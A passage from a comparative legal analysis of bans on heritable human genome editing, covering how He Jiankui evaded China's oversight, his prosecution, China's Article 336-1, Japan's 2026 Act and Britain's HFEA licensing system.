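China therefore already had a rule. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, a commentary written after the new crime took effect, offers two reasons why the 2003 guidelines failed. First, officials apply ministry guidelines less evenly than criminal law, especially in regions that have more freedom to pursue economic growth. Second, the guidelines were ten years older than practical CRISPR editing. The first reason is more convincing. The guidelines already covered embryos obtained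 by "genetic modification", whatever the tool, so they did not need updating for CRISPR, but nobody was checking whether researchers complied.

### How He got past each check

Most of what is known comes from two official accounts, a January 2019 report by Guangdong provincial investigators and a Shenzhen court's verdict that December. The state news agency Xinhua published a summary of each. The court heard the case in private. Both accounts blame He and his team rather than the institutions around them, which suited those institutions, so they are better evidence of what He did than of what others failed to do.

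Funding is usually the first check, because a grant committee reads a proposal before paying for it. The investigators found that He raised the money himself, put together a private team from June 2016 and deliberately avoided supervision. His employer, the Southern University of Science and Technology, said he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018 and it had not known about the project.

The second check was ethics review. The 2003 guidelines required a committee at the researcher's own institution to approve work on embryonic stem cells, and a 2016 rule extended ethical review to all biomedical research involving people. He Jiankui forged the approval. Sixth Tone reports that many experts asked why a local hospital should have the power to approve such an experiment at all. Real approval from a careless committee would not have made the experiment any safer. Peng, Lv and colleagues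 (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, add that researchers who work in secret can bypass review because regulators know much less than they do.

He then recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, because he wanted to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein HIV uses to enter cells. Chinese rules bar people with HIV from fertility treatment, and clinics test for it. According to the investigators, He arranged for other people to take the volunteers' blood tests. One couple withdrew, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant.

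He Jiankui needed people who could handle embryos in the laboratory. The court found that he conspired with Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, embryologists at medical institutions in Guangdong, so the specialists best placed to refuse the work were part of his team.

Embryo transfer was the last point at which someone could have prevented the births. The court found that the doctors who performed the transfers did not know the embryos were edited. They were qualified, the procedure was routine, and they relied on what the laboratory told them, so this step did not stop He Jiankui.

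He's team entered the trial in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry on 8 November 2018, about twenty months after the experiments had begun. A registry is a public list, and researchers can start work without an official approving their entry. Even so, registration was the only formality that helped to expose him. A reporter for MIT Technology Review found the documents and published the story on 25 November. He had been planning a publicity campaign, and the Associated Press published its interview with him within hours. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public.

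On 29 November the science ministry quickly announced sanctions against those involved, and the university dismissed He in January 2019. But the case came to light because He wanted credit for it and left a public trail, so we can learn little from it about how long a team could have hidden such work if it had tried.

### The conviction for illegal medical practice

On 30 December 2019, the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about a hundred times the largest fine in the 2001 rules. Zhang received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin received a suspended sentence of eighteen months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. All three had pleaded guilty. The court counted three edited children from the two pregnancies, although *Human genome editing* (Townsend, 2020) still described the third birth as unconfirmed.

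No offence in Chinese law specifically covered gene editing at the time, so prosecutors charged the three men under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a doctor's qualification if the circumstances are serious. The court held that the men had used an unproven technique in fertility treatment, knowingly broken the regulations and medical ethics, and disturbed "the order of medical management".

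Sixth Tone reports that many Chinese lawyers were uneasy with this reasoning. Prosecutors had mostly used Article 336 against people who sold dangerous treatments, and it was unclear whether editing an embryo counted as a medical service. The harm to the children was also largely theoretical. The three-year sentence suggests that the court saw this difficulty. Article 336 allows up to three years in a serious case and three to ten years if the offender has badly damaged a patient's health, so three years was the most the court could impose without finding such damage.

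Townsend also argued that the law might have permitted what He and his colleagues did, or at least left it unregulated, if they had held medical licences. Her argument mixes a claim about the crime with a claim about the rules in general.

Article 336 applies to people without a doctor's qualification, so a team made up entirely of licensed doctors would not have been covered. Such a team would be unusual, because embryologists do the editing and many of them are not doctors. Zhang and Qin worked at medical institutions and still had no licence to practise. If one member of a team lacked the qualification, prosecutors could charge that person and perhaps treat the licensed doctors as accomplices. A Chinese lawyer cited by the Library of Congress also suggested the crime of endangering public safety, but that would have stretched the law even further than the charge prosecutors chose.

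The 2001 rules and the 2003 guidelines also applied to licensed doctors. A licensed team would have broken both, and its hospital would have risked a fine of 30,000 yuan, but the doctors would probably have escaped prison. The legislature had good reason to close this loophole, because a ban on dangerous births should not depend on whether the offender has a medical license.

### The new crime in Article 336-1

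China's legislature added criminal penalties within a year. According to NPC Observer's record of the amendment's passage, *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*, the amendment was adopted on 26 December 2020 and took effect on 1 March 2021. It added a new article, usually numbered 336-1, directly after Article 336.

The article covers anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a human or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a human. Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"*, note that it applies whether or not the offender is medically qualified, so licensed doctors are no longer exempt. In "serious" circumstances, the court can impose a fine, a short period of detention or up to three years in prison. In "especially serious" circumstances, the penalty is three to seven years in prison and a fine.

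China's seven-year maximum is lower than Canada's (ten years) or Australia's (fifteen), and an ordinary serious case carries the same three years that He Jiankui received under the old law. China's main gain was therefore clarity, because prosecutors no longer have to argue that an embryologist was practising medicine.

The article does not define "serious", and Wang and colleagues explain that judges will decide case by case. Suppose a clinic transfers a single edited embryo at a couple's request, charges nothing, and the woman does not become pregnant. A Chinese court would have to decide whether this was serious, while a Canadian or Australian court would not, because the offence there has no such threshold. The Chinese court could treat the transfer as serious in itself, or it could decide that a failed attempt with informed consent is not serious enough, which would leave only administrative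 penalties.

The article also omits several acts, including editing an embryo in the laboratory. This omission fits the 2003 guidelines and spares Chinese scientists the uncertainty that researchers in Canada face, but it gives the police less to act on before a pregnancy begins. Chinese law punishes attempts and some preparation for crimes, so police who learned of a planned embryo transfer might be able to act before it happened. They would still need evidence of the plan, and an edited embryo alone would not prove one.

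A less obvious omission is eggs and sperm, since the article mentions only embryos. If someone edited sperm, used it to fertilise an egg in a dish and transferred the result, a prosecutor could argue that the embryo was "genetically edited" even though nobody had edited it after fertilisation. If a doctor put edited sperm directly into a woman's body, the article does not seem to apply, because nobody would have implanted an embryo. Human sperm cannot yet be edited reliably, so this gap will matter more in the future than it does now.

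The article also has no equivalent of Canada's bans on advertising and paying for edited babies.

The doctors in He's case would probably have committed no crime under the new article either, because they did not know what they were transferring. He did not perform the transfers himself, but courts commonly treat a person who commits a crime through someone unwitting as the real offender. In Australia, recklessness is enough to convict the person who places the embryo, whereas China has given doctors no clear reason to question the laboratory.

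### What Chinese scholars think of the article

Wang and colleagues see an advantage in how narrow the article is. The legislature criminalized one act that almost everyone opposes and left other uses of gene editing to rules that officials can change more easily. They also argue that the vague threshold allows judges to consider new regulations and concerns as these develop. But the vagueness also makes it harder for a scientist or a clinic to know in advance what counts as a crime, and a criminal law should be clearer than most about this.

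Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, is more critical. He argues that the law changes too slowly for the technology, is poorly connected to ethics review, and could discourage research by relying heavily on criminal penalties. His strongest point is that the law is hard to enforce. Evidence of gene editing consists of specialised experiments and data, which are hard for investigators to collect. Several departments also share oversight, so they may all miss a case or punish the same act twice.

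Li's worry about discouraging research is weaker, at least as an objection to Article 336-1, because researchers can study an edited embryo without transferring it. The worry would be stronger if the legislature extended the crime to laboratory work.

Li also surveyed public opinion, with 1,080 valid responses. Only 12 per cent of the least educated group had heard of the He case, compared with 44 per cent of the most educated. This matters little for deterring scientists, who all know about He, but it matters more for couples who might be recruited for a similar experiment, because those who have never heard of the case are less likely to recognise the experiment as forbidden and report it.

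Sixth Tone accepts that the new crime means prosecutors will no longer have to stretch existing law, but calls criminal prosecution "an effective, but blunt weapon" and would rather strengthen ethics review through national committees for risky projects. Peng and colleagues also argue for stronger oversight. They found that Chinese researchers needed approval only from their own institution's committee, that no law gave these committees their authority, and that the penalties for avoiding them were probably too small. They want one statute on human germline editing and one clear regulator, and cite Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia as examples. Canada has a single statute but has lost most of its licensing system, so a unified law would not by itself give China the oversight they want.

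### The administrative rules around the crime

China has also raised the penalties outside the criminal law. Its Biosecurity Law, passed in October 2020, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk and requires approval for the first two. According to Wang and colleagues, prohibited biotechnology work carries a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or of ten to twenty times the illegal income. The people directly responsible can lose their professional certificates and be banned from the field for ten years or for life. The smallest of these fines is more than thirty times the largest in the 2001 rules.

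A lifetime ban probably frightens a working scientist more than a fine does, and it doesn't require proving a "serious" transfer in criminal court. A separate law on science and technology, passed in 2021, puts researchers who seriously break the rules in a national database that affects their promotions and grants. He Jiankui had raised his own money and left his university's payroll, so a threat to his grants probably wouldn't have stopped him.

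The government has also tried to repair ethics review. In October 2019 it established a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee with a subcommittee for the life sciences. That year the health commission proposed rules that would classify gene editing as high-risk and require national approval before any clinical research with it. Peng and colleagues make clear that these rules were a draft for public comment, although Wang and colleagues describe them as already in force. The State Council, China's cabinet, later issued a binding regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies, which took effect on 1 May 2026. It requires hospitals to register such research nationally, and the health authorities must approve a new technique before it enters ordinary treatment.

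China's most specific current document on heritable editing is an ethics guideline that its science ministry released in July 2024. *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (Wei, 2024) reports that the guideline forbids all clinical research involving heritable editing. It also prohibits genome editing research on germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos for reproductive purposes, so it covers the eggs and sperm that Article 336-1 leaves out. Under the guideline, clinical research could be considered once the risks are understood, safety and effectiveness are established, and society broadly agrees.

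In form, this is another ministry guideline, like the one He ignored. But anyone who does what He did today commits a crime when they transfer the embryo, and the Biosecurity Law may allow officials to punish earlier steps. However, the guideline alone would do little to stop someone who forged an approval, because forgery works whenever the people who receive a certificate do not confirm it with the committee named on it.

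No conviction under Article 336-1 is widely known, but Chinese courts publish only some of their judgments, so there may have been convictions that were not published.

He left prison in April 2022 and returned to research. He said he would work on affordable gene therapies, starting with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In June 2023 he proposed editing mouse embryos, and then human embryos that cannot develop, to test a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease. He said nobody would implant a human embryo in the study. Article 336-1 would not stop that work, because the crime begins only when an embryo is transferred. Gazeta.ru's *Япония введет уголовную ответственность за создание «дизайнерских детей»* (2026), a Russian report on Japan's new law, mentioned in April 2026 that he was back at work.

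### Why Japan acted without a case of its own

Japan's older guidelines had the same weakness as China's. They barred researchers from transferring an edited embryo to a uterus but set no penalty for doing so. They also applied only to researchers, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, which tracks gene-editing rules around the world. They did not cover doctors at private hospitals, who might offer editing as a treatment and were best placed to perform a transfer.

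In 2019, the year after He's announcement, a Japanese government council proposed that the country consider legislation. The process took another seven years. In late 2025 an expert panel concluded that "legal regulation is necessary" to make the guidelines effective, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The panel argued that nobody could yet properly assess the technique's limits and risks, and that unexpected changes might pass to later generations.

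Japan's Cabinet approved a bill in April 2026. The maximum fine is 10 million yen, or about $63,000 according to Qazinform's *Japan to ban gene-edited embryos aimed at creating "designer babies"*, which carried a Kyodo News report. The lower house passed the bill on 16 June and the upper house on 17 July, according to a Jiji Press report on Nippon.com. The Act became law on 24 July 2026, and its prohibitions and penalties start on 24 July 2027.

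Japan's cloning law of 2000 already punished the transfer of a cloned embryo with up to ten years in prison. It also required scientists to notify the government and wait before making certain unusual embryos for research. The 2026 Act applies the same approach to genome editing and leaves cloned embryos to the older law.

### What the Japanese Act forbids

In the health ministry's text, Article 3 of Japan's Act on the Regulation of the Handling of Human Genome-Edited Embryos (*ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律*) bans anyone from transferring an edited embryo, egg or sperm into the womb of a human or an animal. The only exception is for certain transfers to animals in which a placenta has no chance of forming.

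The Act closes gaps that the Chinese article leaves open. It covers edited eggs, sperm and the cells that develop into them, and any embryo formed when an edited egg or sperm meets an unedited one. It defines the womb as a woman's internal reproductive organs, so a doctor who put edited sperm there would seem to break the rule even without an embryo. It has no threshold of seriousness, and it applies to everyone, including doctors at private hospitals.

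The Act covers techniques that cut or change DNA at a chosen place, and the Cabinet can add others that affect how genes work. The health ministry's panel paper, *「法的規制」の具体的内容（案）*, a proposal for the rules, gave the example of epigenome editing, which changes the chemical marks that help to switch genes on or off but leaves the DNA sequence unaltered. Because the Cabinet can add techniques by order, Japan avoids one of the problems Li sees in the Chinese law, the need for a new statute each time the technology changes.

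### How notification works with the crime

Basic research remains lawful in Japan, but scientists must notify the government first. The plan must state who will do the work, how many edited embryos they will make or use, how and when they will make them, and what the research is for. Depending on that purpose, the responsible minister is the health minister, the science minister or the prime minister, who delegates most of this role to the Children and Families Agency.

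Once the government accepts the notification, the scientist has to wait 60 days before making, receiving, importing or using any edited embryos. Ministers can shorten the wait if they find the plan suitable. If the plan does not meet official guidelines, they can order the scientist during those 60 days to stop or to change it.

Suppose a laboratory in Osaka, like the Canadian laboratory in the earlier example, wants to edit donated embryos to study miscarriage and destroy them after five days. If the government accepts its plan on 1 August 2027 and raises no objection, the laboratory can start around the end of September. Unlike the Canadian scientists, its scientists will then know that they are acting lawfully. If they start in August, they commit a crime even though nobody has attempted a pregnancy.

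The penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach:

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Transferring an edited embryo, egg or sperm to a human or animal womb | 10 years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both |
| Making, receiving, importing or using edited embryos without notifying the government, or after a false notification | 1 year in prison or a fine of 1 million yen |
| Disobeying an order to stop or change the work | 1 year in prison or a fine of 1 million yen |
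| Starting before the waiting period ends | 6 months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen |
| Failing to keep records or make required reports, or refusing an inspection | a fine of 500,000 yen |

A company or institution can also face the fine when one of its staff commits the offence.

The second row is the most useful to the police. Someone who tried to repeat He's experiment in Japan would have to either notify the government of a false plan or not notify it at all. Either way, they would commit a crime as soon as they made the first edited embryo, and prosecutors would not have to prove that they intended a pregnancy. In China, the equivalent conduct is mainly an administrative matter until someone transfers an embryo.

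Notification is a weaker control than a licence. An Australian scientist cannot start until a committee agrees, whereas a Japanese scientist can start if ministers do nothing for 60 days. An overworked ministry could therefore let a bad plan through by default. Ministers can reduce this risk by ordering work to stop after it has begun, and their forthcoming guidelines may reduce it further by requiring ethics review before a scientist submits a plan. The current guidelines require review by the institution's ethics committee and confirmation by ministers. When parliament passed the bill, an attached resolution asked the government to ensure that the new guidelines also provide for proper review.

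Under the Act, officials may enter the offices and laboratories of people who have notified the government, look at their papers and question them. They have no such power over someone who never notified, and they may not use inspections to investigate crimes. A secret team like He's would be a matter for the police, who would first need a reason to investigate.

Members of parliament addressed this problem in a resolution, which the health ministry reproduces in its overview, *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律（令和８年７月17日成立）の概要* (2026). They asked the government to prevent secret transfers by making the duty to notify widely known and by setting up a channel for advice and tip-offs about unreported or illegal work. They also asked ministries to share what they learn and to work with the police where necessary. Unlike the Act, the resolution does not bind the government, but a reporting channel is a sensible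 response to the He case, in which several people knew about the project before the authorities did.

The Act does less about doctors who transfer an edited embryo unknowingly. They would commit no crime, because Japanese criminal law generally punishes only intentional acts. The Act requires laboratories to keep records of each edited embryo and to report when they hand one over, export it, destroy it or lose it. Officials could therefore trace embryos from an honest laboratory, but nothing requires the doctor to check the records or reports.

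The health ministry's notice to local governments, *「ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律」の公布について* (2026), says the government still has to write the detailed orders and guidelines before the Act takes effect. Laboratories that already hold edited embryos when it takes effect will have six months to submit their plans.

Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, welcomed the law in a letter to *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. According to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026), he argued that countries need to coordinate because people may seek the procedure where the rules are weaker. He also thought that better safety data and changing ethical views might one day justify revising the ban. The Act allows for this by requiring the government to review it within five years of its start, by July 2032. In a resolution, Parliament asked the government to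 listen to patients with inherited diseases, disabled people and their families, doctors and ethicists when it considers clinical use.

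## How does Britain enforce its ban through licences?

Nobody in Britain may make a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Japan's new Act, by contrast, lets a scientist start editing embryos if ministers raise no objection within 60 days. Parliament created the HFEA through the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. It started work in 1991 and was the first body of its kind in the world.

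The Act also creates serious criminal offences, so Britain does not rely on regulatory gatekeeping alone. Most of these offences serve to keep people within the licensing system. But transferring a cloned or edited embryo to a woman is banned outright, and the HFEA cannot license it.

### Why every step needs a licence

Section 3 of the Act forbids anyone to create an embryo "except in pursuance of a licence". The same rule applies to keeping or using one, with a narrow exception for contractors working for a licensed clinic under a written agreement. Section 4 extends the system to eggs and sperm. Nobody may store them without a licence, and nobody may collect, test or process them for use in patients without a licence or such an agreement.

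Suppose a scientist rents a private laboratory in Manchester and plans to repeat He Jiankui's experiment. Without a licence, collecting the women's eggs, fertilising them, and keeping the embryos in an incubator to edit them would each be a crime. The police could act at any of these points, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone had edited an embryo or meant to start a pregnancy. Under China's Article 336-1, the scientist would commit a crime only by transferring an edited embryo to a woman's body.

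The HFEA may grant licences for treatment, storage, research and some non-medical services, "and no other licences". It could not approve a pregnancy with an edited embryo even if all its members wanted to. This partly answers Charo's worry that regulation moves decisions to unelected experts. In Britain, experts decide which laboratories are competent and which research projects are worthwhile, but Parliament has kept the decision on whether to allow edited or cloned births.

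The Act governs keeping and using embryos only outside the woman's body, so once an embryo has been transferred, the HFEA has no further licence to refuse.

### The person responsible

Every licence names one individual, the "person responsible", who supervises the licensed work. For a treatment licence, this person needs a degree or similar qualification in medicine, biology or nursing and at least two years of relevant experience. The HFEA must also be satisfied that their character is suitable.

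The person responsible must make sure that staff are suitable, that equipment and working practices are sound, and that the clinic keeps and disposes of embryos properly and obeys the conditions of its licence. If something goes badly wrong, such as a mix-up of embryos, they must notify the HFEA and send it a report on the cause.

This makes the person responsible a gatekeeper of the kind Kraakman described. If an embryologist in the clinic edits an embryo, the person responsible may lose their career, even if they did not know about it. They therefore have reason to ask what the laboratory is doing, which the doctors who performed the transfers for He Jiankui apparently did not do.

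The weakness is that the person responsible may also be the licence applicant, and may own the clinic or depend on it for a salary. If that person is the wrongdoer, the HFEA has to rely on its own inspectors or on a member of staff willing to report the boss.

Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false or misleading information to obtain a licence also commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. Submitting a forged ethics approval like He Jiankui's to the HFEA would probably break this rule.

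### Inspection, suspension and the register

Schedule 3B of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires the HFEA to inspect licensed premises at least once every two years. Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, watch the staff at work, copy records and take away anything they need for a licensing decision. To enter an unlicensed laboratory, they need a warrant from a magistrate, who must see reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence there. The warrant allows them to bring the police and force entry.

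Unlike Canadian inspectors, British inspectors have a routine power to look for cloning or editing, because they oversee every use of an embryo in a licensed clinic. But if a clinic transferred an edited embryo a week after an inspection, the child could be born more than a year before the next inspection was due. Regular inspections are therefore more likely to discourage such a plan, or to uncover it afterwards, than to interrupt it.

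The quality of inspection is also disputed. Lord Winston, a fertility doctor who helped to develop the genetic testing of embryos, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that inspectors had once called his laboratory the best they had ever visited, and that a different team gave it a terrible review the next year although nothing had changed. He blamed jealousy among inspectors who worked in private practice, and said that a leading colleague gave up embryo research as a result. Hansard (2026), the official record of the debate, gives only his side. His account illustrates how a poor inspector can drive honest scientists out of the field, a risk of gatekeeping that a criminal ban avoids.

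Licence conditions control what happens between visits. Staff must work only on the licensed premises, follow the Act's rules on donors' consent, keep records in the form the HFEA chooses and send it copies on request. They may not pay or accept money for eggs, sperm or embryos without the HFEA's authorisation. The most important condition for a ban on edited births is that holders of research licences may use research embryos only for the research project. A scientist therefore cannot lawfully pass a research embryo to a treatment clinic, even if the embryo is unedited and healthy.

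The HFEA can suspend a licence immediately, for up to three months at a time, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that it could revoke the licence. The clinic can ask the HFEA to reconsider, but the licence stays suspended in the meantime. In March 2024, the HFEA suspended the licence of the Homerton Fertility Centre in London after freezing errors led to the loss of some patients' embryos.

Revoking a licence takes longer. The HFEA must give notice and reasons, and the clinic has 28 days to ask to respond. A clinic that loses can ask an appeals committee to decide the case again, and can then go to court on a point of law. Even so, the HFEA never has to prove a crime, and can revoke a licence because the person responsible failed in their duties or because the premises are no longer suitable. A regulator with a lower standard of proof will succeed more often than a prosecutor, which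 raises the chance of punishment in the multiplication model of deterrence.

The HFEA also keeps a register of fertility treatment, which records the patients, the use of donated eggs and sperm, and the people who were or may have been born as a result. The public uses it mainly to help people conceived with donated eggs or sperm learn about their origins. The police can also obtain much of the information when they investigate an offence, but not the identity of donors.

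The register would help to trace the children and clinics involved in a scandal, but it would probably not reveal an edited embryo, because the clinic supplies the entries and would report an ordinary treatment. An independent count of every embryo made, transferred, stored and destroyed would be harder to falsify. The Act requires clinics to record each mixing of eggs and sperm. But Winston, complaining about success rates for frozen eggs, told the Lords that when he asked, the HFEA could give figures for transfers and pregnancies but not for how many eggs became embryos or what happened to those embryos. If he was right, the regulator also has no running total that would show if an embryo went missing.

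### The permitted embryo

Section 3(2) forbids placing in a woman any embryo other than a "permitted embryo". A permitted embryo must come from an egg produced by a woman's ovaries and fertilised by sperm produced by a man's testes. Nobody may have altered the nuclear or mitochondrial DNA of the egg, the sperm or any cell of the embryo, or added a cell to the embryo.

The rule lists what is allowed and forbids everything else, so it bans cloning and editing without mentioning either. A cloned embryo does not qualify because no sperm fertilised the egg, and an edited one does not qualify because someone altered its DNA. An embryo made from artificial eggs, which scientists hope to grow from skin cells, does not qualify because the eggs did not come from an ovary. Techniques that nobody has invented yet are also illegal by default.

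The same section forbids placing altered eggs or sperm in a woman, so unlike China's Article 336-1, it covers edited sperm. Ministers can make exceptions by regulation only for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Britain has used this power to license mitochondrial donation.

The offences fall into two main tiers:

| Act | Maximum penalty |
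|---|---|
| Placing in a woman an embryo, egg or sperm that is not permitted | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Keeping or using an embryo beyond the 14-day limit, or placing one in an animal | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Creating, keeping or using an embryo without a licence | 2 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Giving false information to obtain a licence | 2 years in prison, a fine, or both |
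| Obstructing an inspector | a fine |

In England and Wales, nobody can start a prosecution under the Act without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and Northern Ireland's Director has the same role. In Canada, a member of the federal cabinet makes the equivalent decision. Both directors are professional prosecutors, so a case is less likely to depend on politics.

The British ban on transferring a forbidden embryo does not mention the offender's state of mind, whereas Canada punishes only those who act knowingly and Australia requires at least recklessness. A person working under a licence has a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps and "exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. English courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, so a judge might still insist on proof of knowledge. But staff would hardly need the defence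 if ignorance alone protected them, which suggests that Parliament meant to reach careless doctors too. A doctor transferring embryos in Britain therefore has a stronger legal reason to question the laboratory than a doctor in any of the other countries described so far.

### The cloning gap of 2001

Britain adopted the permitted-embryo rule after its earlier wording failed in court. The original 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In January 2001 Parliament widened the purposes of embryo research, and the government assumed the HFEA could now license scientists to clone embryos and take stem cells from them.

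The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged this assumption that summer in a case brought in the name of its director, Bruno Quintavalle. It argued that because no sperm takes part in nuclear transfer, a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under the Act, and the HFEA had no power to license anyone to make one. If the Alliance won, the government would probably have to go back to Parliament, where opponents of cloning could press for a full ban.

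On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. According to the case summary *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane held that an embryo under the Act had to be the product of fertilisation, which a clone had never gone through. The Pro-Life Alliance wanted stricter control of cloning, but on the judge's reading there was almost none. As well as stopping the HFEA from issuing licences, the ruling meant that nobody needed a licence to make a cloned embryo, the 14-day limit did not apply to it, and placing it in a woman was not an offence under the Act.

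Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The Act contained essentially one crime, placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years. It did not regulate laboratories, so while Crane's ruling stood, a scientist could still have cloned human embryos without a licence, inspection or a time limit. The journal article *Cell phoney* described the same danger, that the creation and use of such embryos would be unregulated if nuclear transfer fell outside the 1990 Act.

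The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002. It held that a cloned cell did fall within the definition (*Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*). The Alliance took the case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

Five judges decided the case on 13 March 2003. According to ICLR's law report, *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, they had to settle whether a cloned embryo fitted the Act's definition and, if it did, whether another clause prohibited the HFEA from licensing it. That clause banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The judges held that it did not apply, because cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg that is not yet an embryo.

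The judges interpreted the definition in light of Parliament's purpose. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body and mentioned fertilisation only because it took that method for granted. He said Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, since it did not know they were possible. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat Acts as "always speaking", which means applying their words to present conditions.

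Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, a commentary hostile to the ruling, disputed Bingham's claim about what Parliament knew. It pointed out that the Warnock Report had discussed making embryos by nuclear replacement in 1984, six years before the Act. On this view, Parliament understood the difference between nuclear replacement and fertilisation, and chose to write about fertilisation.

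The critic has a good point about the history, since Parliament must have had some form of cloning in mind when it passed the clause on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. But the clause also undermines the critic's conclusion, because a Parliament that banned one kind of cloning outright is unlikely to have wanted to leave another kind unregulated. The Lords probably reached the right result, even though Bingham's premise was weak.

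Parliament then removed the problem by dropping fertilisation from the basic definition of an embryo in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. An embryo is now "a live human embryo", and the term includes an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Ministers can extend the definition by regulation, with the approval of both Houses. The 2008 Act also introduced the rule on permitted embryos, which made the emergency Act of 2001 unnecessary.

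### What a gate owes to its definition

The 2001 episode exposed a risk that is greater for licensing laws than for simple bans. The need for a licence, the inspections, the consent rules, the 14-day limit and the offence of wrongful transfer all depended on the word "embryo". When a court narrowed the meaning of that word, all of these controls stopped applying to cloned embryos at once, and the Alliance did not have to show that any of them was unwise or unfair.

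When Parliament repaired the law, it created a single crime in 19 days but took until 2008 to rewrite the licensing law. A government that relies on licensing might therefore want to keep a short criminal ban in reserve that covers the final harmful act, whatever method is used.

Courts can also make up for a bad definition, but a government should not count on it. The litigation lasted from the summer of 2001 until March 2003, and the High Court's reading was a natural one. The judges who overturned it were settling a dispute about licences, with nobody on trial. Judging by the argument over Canada's editing clause, a court might hesitate to read the same words as broadly if a scientist faced ten years in prison.

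The permitted-embryo rule is much safer than the old definition because a new method has to qualify before anyone can use it. But this also means that a safe and useful treatment remains illegal until Parliament allows it. The rule also still depends on the word "embryo". It forbids placing an embryo in a woman unless the embryo is permitted, so it would not cover something that a court decided was not an embryo.

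Scientists are already growing possible candidates from human stem cells. These structures, called stem cell-based embryo models, imitate early development and are made without any egg or sperm. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, told the Lords in June 2026 that the models "may verge on becoming real human embryos" and that researchers currently follow a voluntary code. If a model became good enough to develop into a child, a court would have to decide whether it was "a live human embryo", a phrase the statute explains only by repeating it. Ministers have the power to extend the definition first, but they would have to notice the problem in time.

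### A licence to edit embryos

The original 1990 Act barred the HFEA from licensing researchers to alter the genes of an embryo's cells unless regulations allowed it. The 2008 reform removed that barrier for research but kept it for treatment. In February 2016 the HFEA announced that it had approved an application from Kathy Niakan, then at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit human embryos with CRISPR.

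Niakan wanted to know which genes a human embryo needs in its first week, a period when many pregnancies fail. She planned to switch off one gene at a time, starting with OCT4, and see what went wrong. She expected to use 20 to 30 embryos for each gene. The HFEA added editing to a research licence she already held, so it knew her laboratory before it considered the proposal.

The approval came with strict limits. The embryos had to come from patients who had finished fertility treatment and had given informed consent to donate them, and the work could not begin until a separate research ethics committee had approved it. The team planned to stop each experiment after seven days, half the legal limit. Nobody could place the embryos in a woman, and the HFEA could not have waived this limit because the Act forbids any such transfer.

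The law also required the HFEA to satisfy itself that the research needed human embryos. Research licences last for at most three years, so the scientists have to justify their work again to continue.

In September 2017 Niakan's team reported in *Nature* that they had edited 41 embryos. Embryos without a working OCT4 gene generally could not form a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the uterus.

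Niakan's experiment in Britain was almost the same as the one at the Canadian laboratory described earlier, whose scientists cannot be sure whether they are breaking the law. Before she started, Niakan was able to find out whether her work was legal.

As in Australia, licensing the research also helps enforce the ban on edited births, because the regulator learns who is most able to break it. If Britain had forbidden the research, some of these scientists would have moved abroad or changed subject, and the HFEA would know less about who had the skill.

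One objection to licensing this research is that it makes the forbidden act easier, because each experiment improves the technique and trains more people to use it. This objection has some force, but scientists in China and the United States have developed the same techniques, so a British refusal would have slowed the field only slightly. Opponents of embryo research also object to destroying embryos, whatever the licence conditions.

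### What the HFEA cannot do

The HFEA mostly supervises ordinary fertility treatment, which has become much more common. Its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), reports that just over 6,000 patients had IVF in 1991 and more than 52,000 in 2023. About one in 32 British births now follows IVF. In the 1990s, clinics typically belonged to the National Health Service or to the doctors who ran them. Most are now private, many belong to large groups with outside investors, and patients pay for 73 per cent of treatment themselves.

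The system handles this work fairly safely. A little over a hundred clinics carried out more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25, and incidents occurred in less than 1 per cent of them. But clinics report their own incidents, so the figure depends partly on their honesty. The briefing doesn't give the number of inspections or of licences that the HFEA refused, suspended or revoked, which would better show how strictly it enforces the rules. The briefing also mentions no prosecution for cloning or editing, and there is no well-known case of one.

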